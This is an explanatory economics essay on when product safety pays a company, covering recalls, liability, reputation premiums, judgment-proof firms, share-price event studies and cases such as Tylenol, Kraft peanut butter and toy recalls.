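# Do commercial incentives and safety compete or complement each other? Evidence from drugs, cars, software and AI

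## When does it pay a company to make its product safer?

Companies that sell medicines, cars, software or artificial intelligence (AI) systems all have to decide how much to invest in safety. Safety investment is the money or staff a company commits, or the delay it accepts, to lower the chance or size of harm from a product. For example, a drug maker can run a longer trial, and a software firm can hold back a release while its engineers look for security holes.

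A company can profit from spending on safety up to a point, and lose business to less careful rivals if it spends more. The first few million dollars may save the company much more than they cost, because customers avoid dangerous products and accidents are expensive. The next few million may save mostly other people's money, and a company that spends them may have to charge more or ship later than a rival that doesn't. So people who argue that safety sells and people who argue that it puts a company at a disadvantage can both be right about the same company in the same year.

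### Recalls, liability and trust

An unsafe product can cost its maker money in several ways. The most visible is a recall, in which products already sold are removed or repaired because they are unsafe or break a safety rule. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) counts a software update as a recall if it fixes a safety defect. Its example is Tesla, which in 2021 changed its Autopilot driver-assistance software over the internet without telling the US car regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency replied that the law requires carmakers to notify it.

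In the United States, manufacturers start most recalls themselves. NHTSA can force a carmaker to notify owners and remedy a safety defect, but it classed only 21% of the 25,450 recalls it supervised between 1966 and December 2021 as "influenced" by the agency. According to Astvansh and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can compel recalls of food and medical devices but has to press companies to recall drugs. The FDA recorded only 0.34% of its recalls from October 2002 to October 2020 as mandated or influenced. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which covers household goods, can order a manufacturer to bring a product up to standard, replace it or refund the buyer. A company that starts a recall itself may still be under legal pressure. The FDA's definition of a recall covers products against which it would otherwise take legal action, such as seizing them, and companies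 that recall drugs know this.

Product liability is the legal duty of a maker or seller to compensate people harmed by a defective product. Under strict liability, the company pays whenever it causes the harm, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Under either rule, the company may have to pay strangers as well as customers. This matters because much of the harm from a product can be an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the company and its customers, such as a pedestrian hit by someone else's car because its brakes were bad.

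Buyers rely on trust when they cannot check a product's quality before they buy. If an accident damages that trust, customers may leave, costing the company money even if no court or regulator acts.

### A worked example

Suppose a product can cause one accident, which would do $1,000m of harm. The chance of the accident is 10% if the company spends nothing on safety and 0.10 × e^(−x/10) if it spends $x million, so each extra $10m removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The numbers are invented, but the set-up follows *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), where the best level of care minimises the cost of precaution plus the expected harm.

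The socially optimal level of safety minimises safety spending plus expected harm, whoever bears it. Here that means minimising x + 100 × e^(−x/10), where 100 is the expected harm in $m if the company spends nothing (10% of $1,000m). The sum stops falling when one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, which happens at x = 10 × ln 10, or about $23m. The chance of an accident is then 1%, the expected harm is $10m, and the total is $33m, compared with $100m if the company does nothing. The 24th million isn't worth spending because it would prevent only $0.95m of expected harm.

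Now suppose the company bears 30% of the harm, through lawsuits, recall costs and lost sales, and other people bear the rest. Privately optimal safety is the level that maximises the company's own profit. Minimising x + 30 × e^(−x/10) gives x = 10 × ln 3, or about $11m, which leaves a 3.3% chance of an accident.

Spending on safety increases the company's profit up to $11m. The first million prevents $9.5m of expected harm, of which $2.9m would have been the company's own loss, so even a manager who cared only about profit would spend it. From $11m to $23m, further spending makes the product safer but reduces profit. The 12th million still prevents $3.2m of harm, but it saves the company only $0.95m. Spending $23m instead of $11m would leave the company about $5m worse off and spare everyone else about $16m of harm.

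If the company spends $23m on safety, its own costs come to $26m (the spending plus its share of the remaining risk), compared with $30m if it spends nothing. So a researcher who compared very careful companies with reckless ones could correctly report that the careful ones do better, even though a manager already spending $11m could correctly conclude that the next million won't pay for itself.

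Most of the disagreement then comes down to how much of the harm the company bears. With the same accident and the same technology, the results are:

| Share of the harm that the company bears | Spending that maximises its profit | Chance of an accident | Spending plus all expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | $0 | 10% | $100m |
| 20% | $7m | 5% | $57m |
| 30% | $11m | 3.3% | $44m |
| 50% | $16m | 2% | $36m |
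| 100% | $23m | 1% | $33m |

A company that bears a tenth of the harm spends nothing on safety, although its first $1m would prevent $9.5m of damage. Raising its share from a tenth to three tenths cuts the total cost by more than half, while raising it from half to the whole saves only $3m. This pattern depends on the curve's assumption that the cheapest and most effective precautions come first, which seems a fair description of much safety work. The share can also exceed 100%. If a company would lose one and a half times the harm it did because frightened customers left, it will spend $27m, which is more than the socially optimal amount. Studies of share prices after recalls try to measure how large this loss is in practice.

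Astvansh and colleagues cite estimates that show the same trade-off for an actual kind of product. In 1989, Bromiley and Marcus estimated what a defect in 1.5 million economy cars was worth to the maker, in 1981 dollars. Leaving the defect uncorrected saved $16.5m to $34.5m, and bringing the car out early earned another $12.4m to $20.1m. Legal liability cost $23.6m to $33.6m, which left the maker $5m to $21m ahead. A recall would have turned that gain into a loss, with direct costs of $32.8m to $52.8m and lost sales of $1m to $98m. The range for lost sales is too wide to put much weight on, but the direct costs alone exceed the gain. Care would therefore have been profitable for this defect if a recall was likely, but the lawsuits alone were not enough to make it so.

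### How buyers can pay for safety they cannot see

Lawsuits and recalls both rely on the state. Customers would struggle to replace them by paying more for safer products, because they usually can't tell which products are safer.

George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, in a paper on the market for "lemons", meaning bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a lemon will offer what the average car is worth. Owners of sound cars find this too low and don't sell. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers lower their offers, and more owners of better cars decide not to sell. This can continue until only lemons are left, even if many people would have paid full value for a sound car they could recognise.

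Akerlof's sellers cannot change the quality of the cars they have, but a manufacturer chooses how good to make its next batch, so it can promise quality and then cut it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what could make such a manufacturer keep its promise if there were no courts. They made the buyers' position as easy as possible by assuming that anyone who receives a bad product tells every other buyer at no cost, and that a manufacturer who cheats never again sells anything whose quality buyers cannot check beforehand. They also assumed that managers place no value on honesty in itself.

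Even then, a company's promise of quality isn't credible at the ordinary competitive price. Competition pushes the price of a good product down to what it costs to make, so an honest company earns nothing extra on its future sales and has no profit to lose by forfeiting them. Selling one batch of shoddy goods at the full price, however, brings an immediate profit. Buyers can work this out, so they refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality they can verify, and nobody makes the better product.

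A company has a reason to keep supplying the better product if it can sell it for more than it costs to make. The premium on each sale gives the company something to lose, so it will keep its promise as long as the future premiums are worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay. The comparison fits because customers would rather buy the good product at cost, but no company has a reason to supply it at that price.

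Carl Shapiro worked out how large the premium has to be. The derivation appears in Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission. Call the cost of a good product c(q), the cost of the worst product that a company can sell c(q₀), the price p, and the interest rate per period r. A company that cheats makes p − c(q₀) once and then leaves the market. A company that stays honest makes p − c(q) now and in every later period, and that stream is worth (1 + r)/r times p − c(q). The two are equal when

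p = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)].

Say a safe product costs $100 to make, an unsafe one costs $80, and the interest rate is 5% per period. The price has to be $101 for safety to pay as well as cheating. At that price, a company that passed off the unsafe product as safe would make $21 immediately. A company that kept selling the safe product would make $1 in every period, including the present one, which is also worth $21 today.

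The extra dollar is a return on the money a company loses while building its reputation, not excess profit. Nobody trusts a new company yet, so it has to sell its first $100 product for $80. A dollar per period is a 5% return on the $20 it loses. The published version of the article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), describes the premium as both a deterrent to cutting quality and a repayment of what the seller invested in its reputation.

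The premium is only 1% in this example, but Shapiro's r covers more than the interest rate. Anything that delays or weakens the punishment of a cheat raises the premium, just as a higher interest rate would. If ten periods pass before buyers discover the flaw, his formula puts the premium at about $12.60. He notes that safety features can be hard to detect even after purchase. If buyers detect a product's true quality only one time in twenty, the premium rises to $20, which is as much as the safety cost. Some people who would pay $100 for the safe product will not pay $120, and they will buy the unsafe one or go without.

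High prices attract new companies, but these can't undercut the old ones, because buyers distrust a price too low to give a company reason to maintain quality. Klein and Leffler argue that companies instead compete by spending the premium on things that would lose their value if customers left, such as brand names, expensive signs and advertising. This spending works like collateral. It would explain why an advertisement with no information in it can still reassure people, who can see that the company has spent money it could recover only by staying in business. The evidence they offer is thin. Unbranded products had 7% of the ordinary aspirin market but only 1% of the market for children's aspirin. Parents seem to pay for confidence when the stakes are higher, but a single pair of market shares can't rule out other explanations.

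### When reputation fails

This mechanism works only if customers come back. A company that is about to close, or to abandon a product line, has no future sales to protect. Klein and Leffler point out that the mechanism fails if everyone knows the closing date. Buyers won't trust the company in the final period, so it has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If buyers know only that the company will close some day, the premium can still deter cheating. A broad range of products also helps, provided that customers who are angry about one product stop buying the others.

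The company also has to be patient. At an interest rate of 50% per period, the $100 product in the example has to sell for $110. A manager who needs cash by the end of the quarter may discount the future even more steeply, and no premium that customers would accept will stop such a manager from selling a product less safe than promised.

The failure also has to be visible, and buyers have to know which company was responsible. Rare accidents are a poor guide to how careful a company is. If the probabilities in the worked example are yearly, a company that spends nothing on safety has a 35% chance of going ten years without an accident, and one that spends $23m has a 90% chance, so a decade without accidents is only weak evidence that a company is careful. If buyers can't tell which company made the product that failed, they may avoid the whole industry. The careless company then bears only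 a fraction of the loss it caused, and its careful competitors bear the rest. Economists call this effect on other companies a spillover, a term that also covers a rival's gain from someone else's failure.

The last condition is that the harm falls on the buyer. People pay extra for their own safety and their family's, so a driver has much more reason to pay for airbags than for a bonnet that does less damage to pedestrians. If bystanders would suffer nearly all of the $1,000m loss in the example, the share that reaches the company through its customers could easily be under 10%, and at that level the company spends nothing. Better information doesn't solve this, because buyers may already know what the product does to strangers.

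Where these conditions fail, a legal minimum standard may be cheaper than trust. Klein and Leffler suggest this is so when cheating is very profitable and detailed contracts are expensive to write. Shapiro adds that a minimum standard makes reputation work better. If the law bans the $80 product and the worst legal one costs $90, a cheat can save only $10 instead of $20, and every premium halves. If buyers detect quality one time in twenty, the safe product's price falls from $120 to $110. This also lowers the value of a good reputation, so companies that have one may not welcome the standard. Some customers lose too, because in Shapiro's model the best standard always removes some products that some people would have preferred to buy.

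### When the company cannot pay

Liability law can deter a company from harming bystanders where reputation can't, because a court can make the company pay people who never bought anything from it. But a court can't collect more than the company has. Shavell calls a party judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages it owes, and argues that the unpaid part doesn't deter it. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 debt the same as one that creates a $30,000 debt.

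In the worked example, suppose the law makes the company liable for the entire $1,000m, but the company is worth only $200m. It faces the same calculation as a company that bears 20% of the harm, so it spends $7m on safety instead of $23m. If it is worth $100m or less, it spends nothing. The shortfall in safety spending grows with the possible harm. For an accident that would do $10,000m of damage, with the same probabilities as before, socially optimal spending doubles to $46m. A company worth $300m would spend $11m in either case, because it can't lose more than $300m.

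The cap also affects which products a company launches. For the company worth $200m, precautions and expected damages together come to about $17m, so it will launch a product expected to earn $20m before those costs. But the launch costs society $33m in spending and expected harm, even with the best possible precautions. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

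This argument applies mainly to small companies and extremely large accidents, because a very large company can pay for most of the harm it is likely to do. It also applies less under a negligence rule. A company that takes proper care then owes nothing, so it gains more from its last few dollars of precaution than it would under strict liability. With the numbers above, if proper care means spending $23m, any company worth more than about $368m would take proper care, even if it could not pay for the accident. This assumes that courts know what proper care is and can tell whether the company took it.

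Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish companies that cannot pay full damages from companies that sometimes escape liability. Earlier writers had treated these as one problem. In the paper's worked example, a company that has to pay in three cases out of ten behaves the same way as one whose assets cover three tenths of the damages. But the remedies differ, because raising damages makes the first company more careful and has no effect on the second, which already stands to lose everything it has.

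Compulsory insurance seems like the natural answer, because few judgment-proof companies will buy full cover unless they have to. For the person with $30,000, seven tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that he would never have borne himself. Shavell finds that a requirement to insure leads a company to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful it is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, the requirement can make matters worse. A utility worth $200m that has to hold a $1,000m policy no longer risks its own money, and may skimp on training its operators because the insurer would never know. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, comes to the same conclusion, and warns that a minimum asset requirement may keep out some companies that ought to be allowed to operate, such as a small chemical firm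 that might be able to pay for the harm it can expect to do on average, but not for the worst case.

Another option is to extend liability to a parent company, or to anyone else who has both money and some control over what the company does. Direct safety regulation avoids the problem of a company having too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, because the company has to take precautions before it may operate. But the regulator has to know which precautions to order. And a company that complies doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it may keep selling a product whose expected harm exceeds its value.

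## How much do shareholders lose when a product is recalled?

A company's best level of safety spending depends on how much it would lose if the product failed, and its accounts show only part of that loss. They include the cost of recall repairs, but not sales lost to competitors the following year or lawsuits not yet filed. A listed company's share price offers a way to estimate the whole loss. Investors value a share by what they expect the company to earn in future, so if a recall makes them expect less, the price falls, often within a day or two.

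### How an event study works

Economists measure this fall with an event study, a method that separates the effect of a piece of news on a share price from the movement of the market as a whole. The researcher takes a stretch of ordinary trading days before the news and estimates how the share usually moves with the market. The part of the price change that the market doesn't explain is the abnormal return:

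abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here α is the share's usual daily drift, and β is the percentage by which it usually moves when the market moves by 1%.

Suppose a carmaker with a stock-market value of $50 billion recalls 400,000 cars, and each repair costs $250. Its α is zero and its β is 1.2. The market falls by 0.5% that day, so the carmaker's shares should fall by 0.6%. They fall by 1.6%, so the abnormal return is −1% and shareholders lose $500 million from the recall. The repairs cost $100 million. The other $400 million is what investors expect the company to lose through lower sales, lawsuits and further recalls. If the company were worth $5 billion, the same 1% would be $50 million, or half the repair bill, so a percentage loss is hard to interpret until it is converted into dollars.

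The abnormal return measures only the part of the loss that investors had not already expected. If they thought the recall had a 50% chance of happening, half of its cost was already in the share price, and a $500m fall in market value on the day of the news implies a full cost of $1bn.

Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the recall. If a share typically strays 2% from its predicted return on an ordinary day, researchers can't distinguish a 1% loss caused by a single recall from this normal variation. Averaging across 100 unrelated recalls reduces the noise to 0.2%, which is small enough to detect a 1% loss. But following the shares for 25 days instead of one multiplies the noise by five, to 1%. Event studies are therefore good at detecting small losses over a day or two but poor at showing whether they last.

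### The dispute over Jarrell and Peltzman

The best-known estimates come from *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), which studied drug and car recalls. It concluded that shareholders lost far more than the direct costs of the recall, such as repairing or destroying the defective products, and that competitors' shareholders lost money too. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) repeated the car analysis. It reports that Jarrell and Peltzman's car sample contained 116 major recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981, and that the two put the shareholders' loss at nearly seven times the direct costs.

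Jarrell and Peltzman tried to allow for what investors already knew. If a newspaper had reported a serious defect before the recall, they dated the event from the first story. They also estimated that investors would expect a major recall in about one of every ten two-week periods, but correcting for that expectation made little difference. The average abnormal return from the day before the news to the day after it was −0.81%.

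If the sevenfold figure is right, a manager who considers only the repair bill badly underestimates what a defect will cost the company. Jarrell and Peltzman took it as evidence against the worry that carmakers have too little reason to avoid recalls. But repair costs don't measure the harm the defects did, so a company can lose seven times its repair bill and still bear less than the full cost of the accidents.

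Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalyzed the same car recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers: A Reexamination*. They removed the cases in which other news could have moved the share price, and found no significant effect.

*The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) found that on 64% of the days when the Wall Street Journal reported a recall, it also published another story about the same company. If that story was about poor earnings, an event study could attribute the resulting fall in the share price to the recall. But excluding those days would cut a sample of 116 recalls to about 42 and make the average roughly two thirds noisier, enough for a real loss of 0.8% to miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. So the null result weakens the original finding but doesn't show that shareholders lost nothing.

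Marcus and Bromiley also compiled their own samples of recalls from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. In the 1988 paper, the four big American carmakers lost an average of 0.72% over the two days ending on the day of the news, across 119 major recalls. For the 1989 paper, they searched the newspaper's index and excluded recalls that had been hinted at in the preceding year. The loss for the remaining 91 was 0.64%. Both estimates are close to Jarrell and Peltzman's, although neither paper removed days with other news.

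Both papers found that shares rebounded about a week after the recall. In the later sample, they gained 1.11% over the sixth and seventh trading days, more than they had lost. Investors may have overreacted and corrected themselves. Bromiley and Marcus doubt that the penalty lasts because of the rebound, but their daily figures don't show whether it does. From the day before the news to the seventh trading day after it, the abnormal returns add up to a gain of 0.09%. By the tenth day they add up to a loss of 0.67%, almost exactly the size of the initial loss. Chance alone would typically move the average by about 0.7% over a period that long, so the data fit a permanent loss and no loss about equally well.

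A general rise in share prices could also account for some of the rebound, because the two researchers compared each share with its own past average and didn't subtract the market's movement on the day. Earlier tests had, however, found this simpler method about as reliable as the standard one.

Losses also varied widely between companies and periods. In the 1988 sample, Chrysler's shares fell by 1.09% on the day of the news, while General Motors' fell by only 0.06%. Chrysler came close to bankruptcy in the late 1970s, and the same bill is a larger fraction of a small, troubled company's value. In the 1989 sample, the loss was statistically significant only in 1977–78, when the car safety regulator was enforcing the recall law vigorously.

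### Recalls of other products

Davidson and Worrell (1992), in *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth*, studied recalls outside the car industry and again found that shareholders lost money. They lost significantly more when the company had to replace the product or refund the price than when it could check and repair it. Investors may be estimating what the recall will cost the company, but companies may also replace products mainly when the defect is worse. There was only limited evidence that shareholders lost more when the government ordered the recall than when the company recalled the product voluntarily.

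Shareholders lost an average of 0.63% within five days of a meat or poultry recall, according to research reported in Pork Business's *Meat and Poultry Recalls*. The average loss rose to 1.15% when the recall involved a health hazard, and the most serious hazards, such as E. coli and salmonella, had the largest effect. Investors therefore seem to distinguish dangerous products from those that merely break a rule.

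Later work on cars has not produced an agreed figure. Barber and Darrough extended the evidence to Japanese carmakers in 1996, and found that shareholders of both Japanese and American companies lost money when the companies announced recalls. But a 2017 study by Eilert and three colleagues found no significant average reaction in share prices. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis's review of the marketing research, *Product Recall*, lists average losses ranging from 0.24% to 17.36%, and a gain of 6.06% after a food recall. At the time of the review, nobody had pooled the results in a meta-analysis. The evidence it covered was all American and came mostly from cars, food and consumer goods.

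The 17.36% loss is an extreme case from the recall of Firestone tyres fitted to the Ford Explorer, which Govindaraj, Jaggi and Lin (2004) studied in *Market overreaction to product recall revisited*. They concluded that investors first priced in every loss that might follow, then corrected themselves as they learned the actual costs. The initial fall therefore overstates the cost of the defect, and a routine recall is unlikely to cause one nearly as large.

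Firestone's and Ford's major competitors gained, probably because they sold substitutes for the recalled products. Jarrell and Peltzman, by contrast, found that rivals lost. A recall can send customers to a competitor, but it can make them suspicious of everyone who sells the same kind of product. Regulators may also tighten the rules for the whole industry, an explanation that Dranove and Olsen raised in their 1994 study of announcements about dangerous drugs.

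According to Astvansh and colleagues, the marketing studies suggest that, on balance, a recall causes losses for rivals. But the Firestone case suggests that customers and investors can tell companies apart when the cause of the recall is clear enough.

### Does it cost more to recall early?

Chen, Ganesan and Liu compared two recall strategies for household products in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect its Financial Value?* (2009). A company with a proactive strategy recalls a product as soon as it discovers a danger, while one with a passive strategy waits until it has little choice. Share prices fell further after proactive recalls than after passive ones.

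Chen and colleagues' explanation is that investors treat a proactive recall as a sign of serious trouble. Companies dislike recalls, so managers who start one before they are forced to may know that the defect is bad. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one defect in five is serious and costs the company $500m, while each of the rest costs $50m. Companies act early on 60% of the serious defects and 10% of the minor ones. After an early recall, the chance that the defect is serious is 60%, and investors should expect a loss of $320m. After a late one, the chance is only 10% and the expected loss is $95m. Even if acting early cut every cost by a third, the share price would still fall more than twice as much after an early recall as after a late one.

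In that example, recalling early saves the company money, although an event study would associate early recalls with larger losses. The study would compare companies that acted early with companies that waited, and the two groups may have had different defects. A manager needs to know what would have happened to the same company, with the same defect, if it had waited.

Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, studied share prices after 280 car recalls between 2005 and 2015, over both the usual short window and a longer period. For the longer period, they used a calendar-time portfolio, an imaginary portfolio of shares in companies with recent recalls that is updated over time. Comparing its returns with the returns expected from market movements can pick up losses that emerge over months. According to MSI's summary of the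 research, *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, the best results for long-term value came from starting the recall voluntarily, making an effort to put things right afterwards and showing commitment to the brand.

The two findings are compatible, since investors may value the shares less when they first learn of the danger and more later, as they see the company handle the recall well. But one study covers household products and the other covers cars, so the comparison is imperfect. The long-run result is encouraging for careful companies, but companies that handle recalls well may also be better managed in other ways that raise their share price.

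Early recalls are still a hard choice for a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's share price, because the loss comes first.

### Are the losses large enough to deter?

Jarrell and Peltzman measured what happens after a recall. A manager deciding whether to fix a defect before selling the car also has to consider the chance that there will be no recall at all. Bromiley and Marcus put the decision into a formula:

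expected gain from selling the defective car = extra income − (chance of a recall × cost of the recall).

One set of estimates covers 1.5 million economy cars and is based on the Ford Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank. Without a recall, the defect left the maker $5.3m to $21.0m better off in 1981 dollars. Dividing that gain by the cost of a recall gives the break-even probability of a recall, above which selling the defective car no longer pays.

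For the cost of a recall, they tried both the direct costs, including lost sales, and the fall in share prices. Ford was worth about $4,212m at the start of 1981, so an abnormal loss of 0.64% came to $27m. The results depend heavily on which recalls and which days go into the average:

| Measure of the cost of a recall | Cost | Break-even chance of a recall, low gain | Break-even chance of a recall, high gain |
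|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs and lost sales | $34m (low) to $151m (high) | 16% | 14% |
| Share-price loss over two days, all recalls | $27m | 20% | 79% |
| Share-price loss over two days, 1977–78 only | $61m | 9% | 34% |
| Share-price loss over two days, Ford's recalls only | $19m | 27% | Never unprofitable |
| Share-price loss over 21 days, all recalls | $8m | 63% | Never unprofitable |

In most rows, the share-price loss is smaller than the direct costs alone, which is hard to reconcile with a loss seven times those costs. Part of the reason is probably that Bromiley and Marcus counted any Ford recall of more than 20,000 cars as major, then applied the average percentage loss to a recall of 1.5 million. Investors would surely have reacted more strongly to a recall that big, so the share-price rows probably understate deterrence.

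The direct-cost row doesn't have this problem, and it still shows a profit from selling the defective car if the chance of a recall is below about 15%. To judge whether the chance was that low, Bromiley and Marcus cite figures from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Between 1981 and 1987, only seven of the regulator's 29 requests to recall American vehicles led to any recall, and companies recalled 11% of the vehicles or parts that the regulator had asked them to. At an 11% chance of recall, selling the defective car would have been profitable in every row except the low-gain case for 1977–78.

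The true chance of a recall is unknown, though it matters more to the argument than any other number. It could have been higher than these figures, because they leave out most recalls, which carmakers started without a request. It could also have been lower, because some defects never reached the regulator's attention.

The 1977–78 row suggests that regulation and investors' reactions can reinforce each other. Vigorous enforcement makes recalls more likely, and the average share-price loss was also largest when enforcement was most vigorous. One two-year period can't establish this, especially one that included Chrysler's troubles and the publicity about the Pinto. But it is a reason not to treat the stock market as a substitute for the regulator, since the market penalty may depend on what the regulator does.

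Managers also have to notice the penalty. Share prices rose after about 40% of individual recalls in the 1989 sample, and the number of statistically significant reactions was about what chance would produce. Bromiley and Marcus argue that a manager who saw only a few recalls could conclude that investors didn't care. One of Ford's financial officers distrusted the share price because he had seen it fall on the day Ford won an acquittal over the Pinto, and rise after the company announced a loss and a large dividend cut. This objection applies only to share prices, since a manager who ignores them will still see the cost of repairs.

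### Dangers that investors never hear about

Event studies of recalls can't measure what a company gains by avoiding them. Bromiley and Marcus suggest that investors expect some number of recalls and revise that number as time passes. If a company goes a long time without one, its share price should gradually rise. The reward for safety would then be spread in tiny amounts over hundreds of days, with no announcement to study. In their sample, share prices rose about 6% more than usual in the six months before a recall, but they didn't subtract the market's movement, so this could reflect a rising stock market.

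The larger gap is that event studies leave out dangers that a company hides and nobody discovers, because there is no news for the share price to react to. The average loss after a recall is therefore the penalty for dangers that became public, and managers who think they can keep a defect secret will give it less weight.

Suppose the carmaker that lost $500m when it recalled 400,000 cars had known about the defect before the launch and could have fixed it for $150m. If its managers were certain the defect would be discovered, fixing it would have saved the company $350m. If they put the chance of discovery at one in five, the expected penalty was only $100m, and fixing the defect would have cost $50m more than it saved. In both cases, a researcher who later studied the recall would find a loss five times the repair bill.

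## Do customers leave after a safety failure, and do they come back?

Measured losses after a safety failure range from almost nothing to nearly 90% of a brand's sales, and some of the worst-hit brands later recovered. These figures come from sales records, which show how many customers left and for how long, whereas a fall in share price after a recall partly reflects investors' guesses about how many will leave.

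### The Tylenol poisonings

In September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. McNeil Consumer Products, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made the painkiller. Tylenol held 35% of the $1bn American painkiller market and earned 15% to 20% of Johnson & Johnson's profits, according to *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982). McNeil's managers expected Tylenol to have more than half the market by 1986.

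By the second morning, Johnson & Johnson had good evidence that it was not at fault. The poisoned capsules came from two plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas, and poisoning at both would have been almost impossible, so someone must have tampered with the bottles in Chicago. The company's chairman, James Burke, still wanted to recall the Extra-Strength capsules. The FBI advised him against it because a recall would show the poisoner that he could cripple a large company, and the FDA thought it might alarm the public more than reassure them. The FDA changed its mind after an apparent copycat poisoning in California, and the company recalled all 31 million bottles of Tylenol capsules. It estimated the cost at $100m before tax, mostly for buying the bottles back and shipping them to disposal sites.

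Sales of Tylenol products initially fell by 80%. The brand's market share fell from 37% before the deaths to a low of 7%, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). Johnson & Johnson presented a new package with three seals 43 days after the first deaths. It also opened a telephone hotline and ran a publicity campaign that cost more than $100m, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*, though that figure may include some recall costs. Tylenol was back above 30% of the market within a year, according to Media Shower's *How Johnson & Johnson Saved Tylenol*. Media Shower, a marketing site, is not a strong source for the exact share, but the Los Angeles Times also reported that the brand regained its lead among non-aspirin painkillers.

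Moore's account suggests why the company thought the rescue was worth the money. It had expected Tylenol sales of $500 million in 1983, and one executive thought the brand would still lead the market with half its old customers. The company as a whole did less well. Its profits grew by an average of 16.9% a year between 1976 and 1982, but by only 4.5% in 1983, and they fell by 6% in 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain stride*. The poisonings may not have caused that slowdown.

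Tylenol is a weak guide to what happens when the maker itself is careless, though managers often cite it as proof that customers reward a company for acting responsibly. In the company's surveys, 87% of Tylenol users said they knew the maker was not responsible for the cyanide deaths, yet 61% said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules again. They feared the product but didn't blame the company. When a company's own carelessness hurts someone, buyers learn that it may be cutting corners elsewhere. The poisonings gave them no reason to suspect this of Johnson & Johnson, because the poisoner could have chosen any brand of capsule. The company could also fix the problem with seals that customers could check for themselves, whereas they can't check a factory's hygiene or the design of a fuel tank.

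Tylenol recovered more slowly from later manufacturing problems than from the 1982 poisonings. Johnson & Johnson recalled 43 children's medicines in 2010 because of flawed manufacturing, as Li, Bapuji and colleagues note in *A cross-disciplinary review of product recall research*. Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, counts more than 50 recalls over two years and reports that the Tylenol brand took years to repair. The comparison is loose, since repeated recalls also keep products off the shelves, but it fits the idea that customers forgive a company more readily for a crime against it than for defects in its own products.

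### How complete is a recovery?

A brand can win back its sales and still be worth less than before. Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe (2007), in *The Impact of a Product-Harm Crisis on Marketing Effectiveness*, showed this for Australian peanut butter. In June 1996, health authorities linked more than 100 cases of salmonella poisoning to peanut butter made by Kraft. Contaminated peanuts from an outside supplier had got into Eta, the cheaper of its two brands. Kraft withdrew Eta and, as a precaution, its main brand, and both were off sale for 21 weeks.

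Van Heerde and colleagues analysed weekly sales at a supermarket chain in New South Wales, from more than a year before the recall to three years after the brands returned. In the first four weeks back, Eta sold 59% less than in the last four weeks before the recall, and Kraft sold 29% less. The longer averages look better, especially for Kraft:

| Brand | Weekly sales before the recall | Weekly sales during the recall | Weekly sales over the next three years |
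|---|---|---|---|
| Eta | 2,427 kg | None | 1,967 kg |
| Kraft | 10,052 kg | None | 11,015 kg |
| Sanitarium (main competitor) | 1,780 kg | 5,319 kg | 2,612 kg |

Van Heerde and colleagues conclude from the weekly pattern that Eta and Kraft seem to have recovered in the long run and Sanitarium seems to have returned to its old level. This is somewhat uncertain, because on average Eta sold 19% less than before and Sanitarium sold 47% more. Sanitarium may have kept some of the customers it gained.

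To test whether the brands had become harder to sell, the researchers used a statistical model in which the effects of price and advertising could change after the recall. Before the recall, a 10% increase in advertising raised Eta's sales by about 3.2% in the long run. Afterwards the estimate was 0.6%, too small to distinguish from zero. Kraft's advertising also became less effective, and the company spent 71% more per week on it. After the recall, a 1% rise in Kraft's price reduced its sales by about 3% in the short run, whereas earlier price changes had no clear effect.

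If customers come back but are less willing to pay and harder to persuade, the company has lost part of the premium that gave it a reason to stay honest, even if its sales fully recover.

*Weathering product-harm crises* (Cleeren, Dekimpe and Helsen, 2008) studied households' first purchases after the same recall and found that customers who had been loyal to the brands and knew them well were the easiest to win back. Johnson & Johnson's surveys had similarly found that frequent Tylenol users were more willing to return than occasional ones. A good reputation therefore reduces the damage a failure does to a company. That may be why Kraft lost less than Eta, but the Kraft brand had been recalled only as a precaution, so this case can't separate the effect of reputation from the effect of the danger.

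### Do customers punish the whole company?

Evidence from the toy industry suggests that angry customers usually don't abandon all of a company's products. If they did, companies that sell many products would have more to lose.

Toy recalls in the United States rose from 38 in 2006 to 82 in 2007. About half of the 2007 recalls involved lead, which can damage a child's brain and which parents can't detect without a test. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) examined what happened to sales. Its data, detailed in a 2009 working paper, came from a panel of American consumers and covered infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. The researchers compared the last three months of each year because about half of all toy sales come at Christmas.

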